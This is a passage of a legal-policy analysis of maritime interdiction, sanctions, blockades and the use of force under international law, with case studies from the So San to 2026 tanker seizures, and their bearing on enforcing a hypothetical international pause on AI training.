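A warship can also board a ship without asking permission if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is stateless. Article 110 of the convention allows this. It also allows boarding on suspicion of piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, or if the ship appears to share the warship's nationality. It does not list weapons smuggling or sanctions evasion as grounds for boarding. The boarding party checks the ship's papers and questions the captain, and its government then asks the state named in the papers whether the ship is on its register. If that state says no, the ship is stateless. The United States holds that any state may then seize the ship and apply its own law on board. Other governments think the seizing state needs a further link, such as the nationality of the owner or crew.

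A state's authority over a foreign ship is much stronger in port, where the ship comes under local law. In 1999 Indian officials searched a North Korean freighter, the Ku Wol San, at an Indian port and confiscated missile equipment, apparently bound for Pakistan, on the grounds that the crew had not declared it. Ahlström (2005) reports in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that India later made clear it would have let a properly declared cargo through. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through the territorial sea, and Ahlström argues that carrying weapons does not end that right unless the weapons are meant for use against the coastal state.

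Governments have sometimes claimed self-defence as a ground for searching foreign ships. France did so in the late 1950s and the 1960s when it searched ships for arms bound for Algeria, and the flag states objected strongly. The remaining ground is an order from the UN Security Council, which can override the flag state's authority.

### The So San

American intelligence tracked the freighter So San from shortly after it left North Korea. On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra intercepted it in the Arabian Sea at Washington's request. The ship flew no flag, and its crew declined to identify it and kept manoeuvring after three warning shots, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Spanish marksmen shot away cables above the deck so commandos could rope down from a helicopter. The commandos found sacks of cement covering 15 Scud missiles with conventional warheads and 23 containers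 of nitric acid, which the missiles burn with their fuel.

Yemen then told the United States that it had bought the missiles for its own defence and wanted them back. On 11 December the Americans let the ship go, and the missiles arrived three days later. The White House spokesman said that the United States had authority to stop and search the ship because it was unflagged, but "no clear authority to seize" the cargo. No treaty forbade North Korea to sell the missiles or Yemen to buy them. In war, the law of contraband lets a navy take military goods on their way to an enemy, but ASIL's *Boarding of North Korean Vessel on the High Seas* points out that Yemen could not reasonably count as a belligerent.

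Politics may have mattered as much as law. Kerr, in *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles*, reports that the release followed phone calls between American and Yemeni leaders, and that the White House suggested Yemen's help against terrorism had influenced the decision. Yemen also promised to buy no more North Korean missiles. If the cargo had been going to Iraq, as American officials apparently feared, UN sanctions would have made it illegal, and the United States very likely would not have released the ship.

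### The Proliferation Security Initiative

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) on 31 May 2003, less than six months after the release of the So San. He said the United States and its allies must have "the means and authority" to seize weapons of mass destruction and their components in transit. The eleven founding countries published the PSI's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* that September.

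In the statement, governments undertake to search suspect ships under their own flags, to act against other suspect ships in their ports and waters, and to make suspect aircraft crossing their airspace land. They also undertake to "seriously consider" letting other states board their ships. These commitments apply only as far as existing national and international law permits. Ahlström notes that the statement therefore creates no new right to board ships and does not provide for boarding a foreign ship on the high seas without consent.

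A new right to board ships would have required a treaty that flag states were willing to join or a binding Security Council resolution. China doubted the legality of the Proliferation Security Initiative, as did Russia before it joined in 2004. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted that April, obliged all states to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials at home and called on them to cooperate against trafficking, but it did not authorise boardings.

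The Proliferation Security Initiative has no secretariat. By June 2018, 105 countries and the Holy See had endorsed its principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*. Participants built working contacts with one another through exercises, and had held 13 by the end of 2004, seven of them at sea. It is difficult to tell how much the initiative has achieved because participants keep their interdictions secret.

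The statement also leaves its targets vague. The governments involved in each interdiction decide which states are "of proliferation concern", and the "related materials" include goods with ordinary civilian uses. Ahlström points out that the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons protect trade in such goods for peaceful purposes, so a suspicious shipment may not violate any treaty.

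### An interdiction from tip-off to confiscation

The United States obtained stronger powers through separate boarding agreements with flag states. Liberia signed the first in February 2004. The Marshall Islands and Panama signed later that year, followed by others including the Bahamas, Malta and Mongolia.

Suppose American intelligence learns that a Liberian freighter has loaded centrifuge parts for a secret enrichment plant. The tip has to identify the ship and preferably the container, because a large vessel carries thousands of containers and a boarding party cannot reach most of them at sea. While a warship follows the freighter, American officials ask Liberia to confirm the ship's registration and permit a search. Liberia can agree, refuse or insist on sending its own people. If it acknowledges the request but does not answer within two hours, the Americans may presume consent, while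 for ships registered in the Marshall Islands the limit is four hours.

The boarding party secures the ship, checks its papers and compares the cargo list with what is on board. If it finds evidence of weapons trafficking, it can detain the ship. It will usually want to take the ship to a port with cranes, where officials can unload and open the containers, but a friendly government has to offer the port.

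Liberia keeps the first right to prosecute the crew and confiscate the cargo, though it can waive that right in favour of the United States. Whichever country acts then needs a law that allows it to keep or destroy the goods. Without one, the shipment may go back to its owner, as the Scuds on the So San did. Even after a lawful search, the law of the sea entitles a ship to compensation if the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it.

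According to Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem*, agreements of this kind allow boardings without separate flag-state consent. They do so only if the flag state has stayed silent, because Liberia and the other flag states kept the right to refuse.

### The BBC China

In September 2003, American and British intelligence learned that the BBC China, a freighter bound for Libya, would leave a Gulf port carrying centrifuge parts. The parts came from a Malaysian factory that worked for the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, whose network sold nuclear technology to several governments. The ship flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, but a German company owned it.

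The Americans and British therefore went to Germany. After the ship had passed through the Suez Canal, German officials asked the company to divert it, and the company told the captain to sail to Taranto in southern Italy. An American warship escorted it, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. Officials searched the ship in port in early October and found several thousand components that were not on its cargo list, which gave them a reason to confiscate the parts. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* reports that the BBC China had been less than two days from Libya.

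Nobody fired a warning shot or boarded the ship against its captain's will. Each step relied on powers that already existed, though the Bush administration presented the seizure as a success of the PSI, and the contacts between governments may well have helped. The operation worked because the owner was in a friendly country, wanted to stay out of trouble and could give the captain orders. The same approach would not work against a cargo on a ship owned by the violating state. According to Dawn, American officials disagreed about how much the seizure had influenced Libya's decision that December to give up its weapons programmes.

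Other deliveries escaped seizure. The cargo taken from the BBC China was the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*. The authorities who seized it missed another consignment of centrifuge components, which reached Libya in March 2004. The Business Recorder reports that Libya itself disclosed this consignment, four months after UN weapons inspections there had begun. Libya was cooperating by then, so the missed consignment did little damage.

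### Searches with the Security Council's authority

Iraqi tankers tried to keep sailing after the UN trade ban of August 1990. On 18 August American warships fired warning shots at two of them, with Kuwait's request for help in self-defence as the legal basis, but the tankers kept going. A week later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 665, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. It called on states with naval forces in the area to take the measures necessary "to halt all inward and outward maritime shipping" and inspect it.

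The resolution does not mention force, but the navies understood it to permit warning shots and, if those failed, disabling fire. They no longer needed each flag state's permission to board. They radioed passing ships to ask about their cargo and destination, boarded the suspicious ones and turned back those that broke the ban. By the end of the Gulf War they had challenged more than 7,500 merchant ships, boarded 964 and diverted 51, according to the US Defense Department. Patrols continued until 2003. They had nearly the same effect as a blockade, but the Council's authority obliged other states to respect them, and no great power was willing to escort Iraq's tankers.

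North Korea has had more protection. Resolution 1874 of 2009 called on states to inspect suspect North Korean cargo in their own ports, and on the high seas only if the flag state agreed. A flag state that refused had to send the ship to a convenient port for inspection. This procedure is of little use when the ship flies North Korea's flag. In June 2009 an American destroyer could only follow the North Korean freighter Kang Nam 1, which eventually returned home.

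In September 2017, after North Korea's sixth nuclear test, the United States proposed letting navies use "all necessary measures" against ships listed by the UN Security Council. China and Russia refused, and Resolution 2375 still required flag-state consent. That December the Council required states to seize ships in their ports if they had reasonable grounds to suspect the ships of carrying banned goods, and allowed states to seize such ships in their territorial waters. North Korea was already avoiding foreign ports by transferring oil and coal between ships at sea.

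Inspections closer to shore have caught some large cargoes. In 2016 Egypt, acting on an American tip, stopped the Jie Shun, a Cambodian-flagged ship with a North Korean crew, near the Suez Canal and found about 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades under a load of iron ore. The ship had to pass through a narrow waterway that Egypt controlled.

### Tankers for Venezuela and Cuba

On 10 December 2025 the US Coast Guard, with naval support, seized the tanker Skipper in international waters under a warrant from an American judge. The ship appeared to be on Guyana's register, but Guyana denied it, which made it stateless. Six days later President Trump declared a "total and complete blockade" of sanctioned oil tankers entering or leaving Venezuela. On 20 December the Coast Guard boarded the Panama-flagged Centuries. The White House called the ship "falsely flagged", according to Fortune (2025), whereas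 the Lowy Institute's analyst says Panama authorised the boarding. Either account could justify the boarding, but on different legal grounds.

The case of the Bella 1 was harder. Guyana had removed the tanker from its register, and during an American pursuit of more than two weeks the ship took a new name, Marinera, and a Russian registration. Russia asked the Americans to stop the chase. With British surveillance help, they seized the ship south of Iceland on 7 January 2026, saying that it was stateless. A senior Russian lawmaker called the seizure piracy. McLaughlin, in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding*, doubts that the ship was stateless. A ship may not change flags during a voyage without a real change of ownership or registry, but international courts give states wide freedom to decide which ships they register, and Russia said it had registered this one properly. On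 the public evidence, the Russian registration was probably valid.

American officials disagreed with Trump about what to call the operation. The Pentagon preferred "quarantine", according to PBS, because a blockade is an act of war that requires a formal declaration and covers all traffic. Representative Joaquin Castro, a Democrat, accepted Trump's term and called the blockade "unquestionably an act of war", as The Week's *Trump vows naval blockade of most Venezuelan oil* reports. Axios' *Trump's Venezuela blockade fuels new legal uncertainty* (2025) points out that an order aimed only at sanctioned tankers could also mean more aggressive law enforcement. The warrants and the claims of statelessness fit that reading. But listing a ship under American sanctions does not give the United States a right to board it, so the legality of each seizure still depended on the ship's flag.

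American troops captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January, and Washington told the new government to stop sending oil to Cuba. In the first eleven months of 2025 Venezuela had supplied the island with about 27,000 barrels a day, roughly half of what it needed to import, according to Reuters' *Cubans Brace for More Hardship as US Pressure on Venezuela* (2026). Trump also threatened tariffs on any country that supplied Cuba, and Mexico stopped its shipments. In February the tanker Ocean Mariner, bound for Cuba, suddenly turned around, apparently because a Coast Guard cutter was nearby. The Maritime Executive's *USCG Cutter Blocks Tanker Bound for Cuba with Vital Fuel Supply* (2026) found no reports of a boarding. If a ship turns back before it is boarded, the navy doesn't need a legal ground for searching or seizing it.

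That spring Just Security's *The United States-Cuba Oil Embargo and International Law* argued that "embargo" was the right word because the two countries were not in an armed conflict and the United States had applied pressure through tariffs, sanctions and diplomacy, without boarding any ship under its Cuba measures. The last point is out of date, because on 28 June the Coast Guard seized the Jaira Provider, a supply ship registered in St Kitts and Nevis, with more than 200,000 gallons of fuel in its ballast tanks. On 5 September it stopped the Comoros-registered Grace, which Mexican naval inspectors then searched in the port of Progreso, according to ABC Audio's *US Coast Guard says it seized ships* (2026).

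Cuba's foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that the American measures were an act of war, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Coast Guard Has Stopped Vessels Carrying Oil to Cuba*. Two boardings do not amount to closing a coast, and the United States allowed a Russian tanker to deliver oil in March. But the pressure has kept growing. In October, CBS News' *U.S. intercepts $3 million worth of fuel shipments to Cuba* (2026) reported 90 intercepted biodiesel shipments, and in November the United States imposed sanctions on five Cuban-flagged vessels (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Targets Cuba’s Oil Tanker Fleet in New Sanctions Crackdown*).

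The seizures themselves removed little fuel. The New York Times put the Jaira Provider's cargo at 210,000 gallons, or 5,000 barrels, less than a fifth of what Venezuela used to send Cuba in a day. The shortage came mainly because governments and shipowners stopped trying to deliver. Cubans had blackouts of up to twenty hours a day, and hospitals could not perform thousands of scheduled procedures.

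### What searches at sea miss

Warships and government ships on non-commercial service are immune from boarding, so a state with a navy can use them to carry its most important cargoes. Much trade also does not go by sea. The American team that searched Iraq after 2003 estimated that the Iraqi government had earned nearly $11 billion illicitly under sanctions. About $8 billion of that came from trade deals with other governments, chiefly Jordan, Syria and Turkey, and much of the oil left by truck or pipeline, where naval patrols could not stop it. North Korea has a long land border with China, and only China can inspect what crosses from its side.

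Air freight is even harder to stop in transit. A state can order a civil aircraft in its airspace to land, but under a 1984 amendment to the main aviation treaty it must not fire on one that refuses. Pilots can also fly around a country that might stop them. Most seizures therefore happen at airports, where customs officers have to find the goods through a tip or by chance. In November 1999, officers at London's Gatwick airport found 32 crates of Scud missile parts, disguised as car components, on a British Airways flight, according to the Taipei Times (2000). The crates were on their way from Taiwan to Libya.

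Small, valuable goods are best suited to air freight. The Jaira Provider's fuel filled the tanks of a 67-metre ship and was worth about $630,000 at $3 a gallon. At 2025 prices, that would buy about twenty H100 chips, which would fit in the boot of a car. A smuggler can send them by courier, a few at a time, without using a ship.

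## When coercion counts as an act of war

An American congressman called the campaign against Venezuelan oil tankers an act of war, and Cuba's foreign minister said the same of the measures against his country. In 1900 that charge could have changed the legal position of every merchant ship in the Caribbean. Today the label has very little bearing on whether a measure is legal, because the UN Charter regulates force rather than war.

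### War as a legal status

Before the First World War, governments could generally go to war without breaking international law. War was a legal status that changed the rights of the countries at war and of everyone who traded with them. Each side could capture the other's merchant ships and close its ports, and many treaties between them lapsed. Neutral countries had to treat both sides alike and let warships search their merchant ships for military cargo.

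A state of war could begin with a formal declaration or with an act of war, meaning conduct so hostile that the victim could treat it as the start of a war. The victim did not have to treat it that way. If a great power shelled a weak country's port, for example, the weak country might prefer to protest and pay what was demanded.

In December 1902 Britain and Germany sent warships to Venezuela to collect debts and compensation. They first intended a "pacific blockade", a nineteenth-century practice of closing a country's ports while claiming to be at peace with it. The United States did not accept that a pacific blockade could stop the ships of third countries. Arthur Balfour, the British prime minister, conceded in Parliament that a blockade involved a state of war, and the two governments then proclaimed a wartime blockade.

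Governments also avoided the legal status of war when it was inconvenient. Japan and China fought from July 1937 without declaring war, partly because a declaration could have cut both off from American arms under the US neutrality laws. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of policy, had a similar weakness, because a government could fight while denying that it was at war.

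### Force, armed attack and aggression

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, signed in 1945, removes that excuse by forbidding "the threat or use of force" against any state, whatever anyone calls the fighting. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The victim must report its actions to the Council immediately. Article 39 adds a third term, aggression, and lets the Council act on a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 103, obligations in the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty, so governments cannot escape Article 2(4) by signing a later agreement.

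Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, which deals with threats to the peace, puts economic cut-offs and blockades in different articles. Article 41 covers measures "not involving the use of armed force", including a complete interruption of economic relations. Article 42 covers action by air, sea or land forces, including blockade. Both articles concern what the Security Council may order, so they do not settle what one state may do alone, but they are good evidence of how the drafters classified the two measures. A government that cuts off trade withholds its own goods but leaves suppliers elsewhere free to sell, whereas a blockading navy stops those suppliers too.

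The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974), adopted without a vote as part of Resolution 3314, lists acts that qualify as aggression "regardless of a declaration of war". Article 3(c) covers the blockade of a state's ports or coasts by another state's armed forces. The list also includes invasion, bombardment and attacks on another state's forces or fleets. It is not exhaustive, but it includes no economic measures. A state's first use of force in violation of the Charter is initial evidence of aggression, though the Security Council can decide otherwise, for example if the incident was too minor. The definition does not affect the Charter's rules on when force is lawful, so a blockade is not aggression if the Council has authorised it or if a victim of an armed attack imposes it in self-defence.

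Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states by themselves. The Assembly wrote the definition to guide the Security Council, which has "rarely if ever" used it, according to *Definition of Aggression*, a United Nations note on its history. But the International Court of Justice has accepted the part about sending armed bands into another country as customary law (unwritten rules that bind all states). In 2010 the members of the International Criminal Court copied the list, including blockade, into their definition of the crime of aggression.

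Few lawyers dispute that a blockade is a use of force. Just Security's *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* (2026) cites the specialists Michael Schmitt and Rob McLaughlin, who hold that a blockade is a use of force even before the navy fires at a ship. The Trump administration has said much the same.

Whether a blockade is also an armed attack matters more to the target, because an armed attack gives it the right to fight back. In a case that Nicaragua brought over American support for armed rebels, the International Court of Justice (1986) reserved the term for the gravest uses of force, which it distinguished by their scale and effects from a "mere frontier incident". The United States has historically treated any use of force as an armed attack. An effective blockade of a whole coast would probably qualify on either view. The equally authoritative French text of Article 51 uses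 "agression armée" for "armed attack", which makes it easier to read aggression and armed attack together. Forcibly stopping a single freighter is much less certain to qualify.

### Why sanctions are not usually force

Article 41 is the main reason most lawyers do not regard sanctions as force. The drafting history supports this view. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Brazil proposed adding economic measures to the prohibition in Article 2(4), and the conference rejected the proposal.

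In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice considered both military and economic measures that the United States had taken against Nicaragua. In early 1984, people working for an American government agency laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports, and nobody warned international shipping. The judges found by twelve votes to three that this was unlawful force, according to the Court's summary of the ruling, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. The United States also ended aid in 1981, later cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent, and banned all trade on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua argued that these steps together amounted to unlawful intervention in its affairs, but the Court rejected this in a single sentence.

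Intervention is a wider category than force. It means coercing a state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. If a total embargo is not even intervention, it can hardly be force. But the judges gave almost no reasons on this point, and Nicaragua had presented the economic measures as intervention rather than force. The judgment therefore supports the majority view without quite deciding the question.

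The embargo was unlawful on the narrower ground that it breached a 1956 treaty in which the two countries had promised each other freedom of commerce. Either country had to give a year's notice before leaving the treaty, but the United States gave notice the day it imposed the embargo. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The Court held that the United States could not be the sole judge of what was necessary, and it found no evidence that the embargo was. The judges said that, without a treaty or some other specific obligation, a state need not keep trading longer than it sees fit.

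Many countries have treaties that limit trade restrictions. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which bind both China and the United States, restrict export bans but contain a security exception. China filed a WTO complaint against American export controls on chips in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security.

A minority of lawyers and a fair number of governments think that severe economic pressure can count as force. They point out that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter refers to "force", while other parts of the Charter refer to "armed force". Developing countries and the Soviet bloc pressed this reading in the 1960s. As a compromise, the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations condemned economic coercion as a form of intervention rather than as force. Two years later, the Organization of American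 States passed a resolution reaffirming that its members must not use economic measures to coerce one another. The International Court of Justice quoted that resolution in the Nicaragua judgment but rejected the complaint about economic intervention.

The best argument for the minority view is that if sanctions kill people on anything like the scale Rodríguez and colleagues estimate, it seems arbitrary to classify them as peaceful while treating a naval stoppage that kills no one as force. But if harm were the test, a refusal to sell that did enough harm could give the target a right to respond with military force. The majority view leaves some serious harm outside the law on force, but it gives governments fewer lawful reasons to start fighting.

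### Countermeasures and suspended treaties

Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as recalling an ambassador or ending aid, and it needs no legal justification. ILSA's *Countermeasures* reproduces a commentary by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, that counts embargoes as retorsion as long as they break no obligation to the target.

A countermeasure, by contrast, would be illegal if the target had not broken the law first. The Commission set out the conditions in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001). Suppose a party to an AI pause begins a forbidden training run. Before taking countermeasures, another party must call on the violator to stop, announce the measures and offer to negotiate. It can take urgent measures first if waiting would defeat its rights, as it might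 when a run lasts only weeks. It might, for example, freeze deposits that an investment treaty protects. It must not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the violator's embassy.

A state may use countermeasures only to obtain compliance and reparation, not to punish. They should be reversible as far as possible, and they must end once the violator has met its obligations. If the violation has stopped and a tribunal with binding powers is hearing the dispute, the state must suspend them. A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If its intelligence service has mistaken a weather-forecasting cluster for a forbidden training run, the countermeasure is itself a breach, and the state may owe compensation.

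Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury. According to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, a state can incur responsibility for excessive ones. (This article is from the International Law Commission's text, not the UN Charter, whose Article 51 covers self-defence.) In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from changing to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. The United States moved to suspend some Air France flights to Los Angeles, and arbitrators found this proportionate. In the 1990s Czechoslovakia responded to Hungary's abandonment of a joint dam project by diverting most of the Danube's water. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that this was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

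Normally only an injured state may take countermeasures. If a state breached an AI pause, every other party would probably count as injured, because the International Law Commission's definition covers the other parties when a breach radically changes the position of them all. Whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures is controversial, and the Commission left the question open.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention provides a separate remedy, which is to suspend the treaty after a material breach. A material breach is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties to a multilateral treaty can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. One party can also suspend it alone if the breach radically changes every party's position, as is typical with disarmament agreements. A state must normally give three months' notice,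 except in cases of special urgency.

Suspension temporarily releases a state from the treaty's obligations, whereas a countermeasure leaves the obligation in place and excuses the state for not performing it. That obligation need not be related to the one the violator broke, although a close connection makes proportionality easier to prove. The parties to an AI pause can therefore use countermeasures while still limiting their own training runs, which makes countermeasures a better fit than suspension.

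### The rules of a wartime blockade

The law of blockade applies only in an armed conflict. Its detailed rules come mainly from custom and from two non-binding expert restatements, the San Remo Manual of 1994 and the Newport Manual of 2025. *A Blockade by the Book* (Rogiers, 2026) uses them to assess the American blockade of Iran.

The blockading state must declare the blockade and notify the enemy and neutral countries. Under the San Remo Manual, the declaration must give the starting date, the duration, the area and a period in which neutral ships can leave. The blockade must also apply impartially to the ships of every country, including countries friendly to the blockading state.

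A blockade must also be effective. The Paris Declaration of 1856 introduced this condition to stop "paper blockades", in which a government announced that a coast was closed and then seized whichever ships it happened to meet. The Newport Manual requires a sufficient probability of capture. A blockade does not end because some ships get through. The warships may wait well out to sea, but they must not operate in a neutral country's territorial waters, and the blockade must not bar access to neutral ports.

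A blockade is unlawful if its sole purpose is to starve civilians. The San Remo Manual also requires the blockading state to let in essential food and medical supplies if the population is short of them, subject to inspection. It prohibits a blockade altogether if the wider harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The Newport Manual rejects this test on the grounds that a blockade is not an "attack" in the technical sense and that no consistent practice supports the test. The US Defense Department's manual follows San Remo on this point.

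A merchant ship that tries to break a lawful blockade risks capture, and a prize court (a national court for ships taken in war) can then award it to the captor. If the ship clearly resists capture after a warning, these rules allow the navy to attack it.

The rules of blockade don't settle whether a state had a right to fight. Suppose country A invades country B. B may blockade A's ports in self-defence, but it breaks the rules if it turns back food ships while A's civilians starve. If A blockades B, it commits aggression even if it follows the rules by declaring the blockade properly and letting food through.

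Commentators on the Iran blockade often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to both. Rogiers finds that the blockade met the conditions and deliberately leaves aside whether the war was lawful. Just Security considers the war unlawful and concludes that the blockade was too, however well the navy conducted it. Both can be right, because a blockade can meet the conditions even when the war it belongs to is unlawful.

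### Ships of countries outside the war

Every effective blockade affects countries that are not fighting. Under the older law of naval warfare, a state at war has "belligerent rights" over those countries' merchant ships, including the right to search them and to capture any that try to run the blockade. But the UN Charter forbids force against any state, and belligerent rights are not among its exceptions. This conflict between the Charter and the older law was mostly theoretical until 2026, when American forces fired on merchant ships from several countries outside the war while enforcing the blockade of Iran.

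Just Security argues that the UN Charter must prevail over the older law of neutrality. Neutrality law developed when war was generally permitted, and it served to protect countries that stayed out. Article 2(4) now protects every state, so a state at war cannot use the older law to justify attacking outsiders. A right of self-defence against one country does not extend to another that has done nothing to warrant force. Therefore, only the Security Council can authorise a navy to fire on neutral merchant ships.

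America's past position makes this argument awkward for Washington. In October 1987 an Iranian missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker re-registered in the United States for protection. American forces destroyed an Iranian oil platform in response, and the United States later told the International Court of Justice that the attack on the ship had justified self-defence. The judges were not convinced that the United States had suffered an armed attack, partly because it was unclear who had fired the missile and at what. They did not directly decide whether an attack on one merchant ship can be an attack on its flag state. Some scholars think it cannot, because Resolution 3314 refers to attacks on "fleets". If the American view is correct, a flag state whose ship is fired on during a blockade has a right of self-defence against the navy responsible.

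There are also good arguments that a state at war may still stop neutral ships. The Charter's drafters knew what a blockade was, and governments have kept the rules on neutral ships in their military manuals ever since. A victim of aggression would also be badly placed if it could close its attacker's ports only to the attacker's own ships, because the attacker could hire foreign ones. Britain took a middle position in 1986, after Iran searched a British merchant ship during its war with Iraq. It accepted that a state fighting in self-defence could stop and search foreign ships reasonably suspected of carrying arms to its enemy. But it based this right on Article 51, so a state whose war is unlawful cannot claim it, and a state acting in self-defence may do only what is necessary and proportionate. Under this position a navy can still inspect cargo, but it is much harder to justify a missile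 strike on a ship that presents no military danger.

### Authority from the Security Council

The Security Council offers the clearest legal basis for forcible enforcement. It can find a threat to the peace without waiting for an armed attack or a breach of any treaty, and it could make such a finding about a non-party's AI programme. In April 1966 the Council called on Britain to stop tankers, by force if necessary, from delivering oil to the port of Beira in Mozambique for the breakaway white-minority government in Rhodesia. British ships patrolled for nine years with sound legal authority, but Rhodesia got its oil by other routes.

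Permanent members can veto a measure against themselves. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII. The General Assembly can debate the matter and recommend a response, but it cannot give states a right to use force that they otherwise lack.

### Self-defence before an attack

States that cannot get a UN Security Council resolution sometimes claim they may strike before the other side does. The traditional test for such claims comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the Caroline, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

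Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and reject any right to act before an attack occurs. Others accept a right to act against an imminent attack, arguing that a government need not wait for missiles to land. The International Court of Justice expressly left the point open in the Nicaragua case. Using force against a danger that may develop years later has much less support. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, claiming self-defence against a future nuclear threat, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter.

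These arguments apply poorly to a data centre. Training a model is not an attack, and the government that orders it may have no plan to attack anyone. If the fear is that humans will lose control of the resulting system, there may be no hostile decision to anticipate. Supporters of a strike could answer that waiting for visible danger might leave no time to act. This is a serious practical argument, but it relies on a disputed forecast rather than evidence of a coming attack, and rivals could make the same claim about many military technologies.

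States that merely feel threatened by a training run cannot claim collective self-defence. Under the Nicaragua judgment, the victim must have suffered an armed attack, declared that it was attacked and asked for help.

A state may plead necessity when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". Unlike a countermeasure, this defence does not depend on an earlier breach, so a state could in principle use it against a non-party. But it cannot excuse the violation of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, and most lawyers put at least the ban on aggression in that group. Necessity might therefore justify breaking a trade agreement, but not bombing a computer. The defence is also unavailable to a state that helped create the danger, which might exclude a country that had led the race to build advanced AI.

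### Consent given in advance

A government may invite foreign forces into its territory, and their actions there do not violate that state's rights as long as they stay within the limits of its consent. Parties to a treaty could therefore consent in advance to inspections, searches of their ships or the removal of undeclared chips. America's boarding agreements with flag states already cover some ship searches.

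It is more doubtful whether a state can consent to force in advance. In 1960 Cyprus accepted a treaty that reserved to Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to "take action" to restore its constitutional order. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still disagree about whether the words could cover an invasion. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 is clearer, because it gives the organisation a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity.

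Lawyers disagree about whether a government's consent under such a treaty still holds if it objects just before the operation. Some consider the consent binding until the state has lawfully withdrawn it. Others require consent at the time of the operation, because Article 2(4) forbids force against a resisting government and Article 103 puts that article above the later treaty. Even on the more permissive view, the operation must stay within the terms of the consent. Resolution 3314's list of acts of aggression includes using forces inside a country in violation of the conditions on which it admitted them. For example, an AI treaty that authorised inspectors to disconnect chips would not justify an air strike on the building that houses them.

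A treaty cannot supply this consent for a state that has not joined it. In the Nicaragua case, the United States complained that Nicaragua was building up excessive armed forces. The judges replied that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted it, by treaty or otherwise, and that this applies to all states. Custom can sometimes extend a treaty's rule to outsiders, but this normally requires widespread practice that governments regard as legally binding. A state that has objected consistently from the beginning can usually remain exempt, so the country most determined to build forbidden AI would have a strong reason to object.

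### What the target may do in reply

A state's response to an unlawful measure must itself be lawful. If the force used against it falls short of an armed attack, the state may take countermeasures, but the International Law Commission's rules do not allow these to involve force. It may also ask other states for political support, but under the Nicaragua judgment those states may not use force on its behalf.

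| Measure | Usual legal class | What the target may lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Protest, or an export ban that breaks no treaty | Retorsion | Restrict its own trade, expel diplomats |
| Trade cut-off that breaks a treaty | Breach, unless a treaty exception applies or it is a valid countermeasure | If it is a breach, bring a claim or take non-forcible countermeasures |
| Boarding a merchant ship with its flag state's consent | Lawful search | Protest; the ship may be entitled to compensation if the suspicion was unfounded |
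| Boarding without consent or another legal ground | Breach of the flag state's rights, and possibly a use of force | The flag state may bring a claim or take countermeasures; self-defence only if there was an armed attack |
| Sabotage | Breach of sovereignty; a use of force if the physical damage is serious enough | Countermeasures, or self-defence if the scale and effects amount to an armed attack |
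| Blockade without a lawful basis | Use of force and listed aggression; probably an armed attack if effective | Necessary and proportionate self-defence, reported to the Security Council |
| Strike on a data centre without a lawful basis | Use of force and normally an armed attack | The same |
| Blockade or strike authorised by the Security Council | Lawful within the limits of the resolution | Seek a change in the Council's decision; no right of self-defence |

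The target can declare any of these measures an act of war, however the law classifies it. Chellaney (2026), in *Blockade as war*, argues that governments often perceive deprivation as an attack, and that legal distinctions then matter less to them than survival. In December 2017 North Korea's foreign ministry called new UN sanctions an act of war, although the Security Council had adopted them unanimously under Article 41. North Korea did not respond with an attack, and within weeks it was discussing the Winter Olympics with South Korea.

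## How economic pressure turns into fighting

Japan attacked after coming under economic pressure, unlike North Korea in 2017. It lost most of its oil supply in the summer of 1941 and went to war with the United States that December. Economic pressure can lead to fighting in five ways. Boarding a ship can end in shooting that neither government wanted. A target that is running out of something vital can attack while it still has some left. A government whose sanctions have failed can turn to force. The target can retaliate somewhere else, against a more exposed opponent. Other countries can join in because one side has sunk their ships or stopped their trade.

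### Incidents during enforcement

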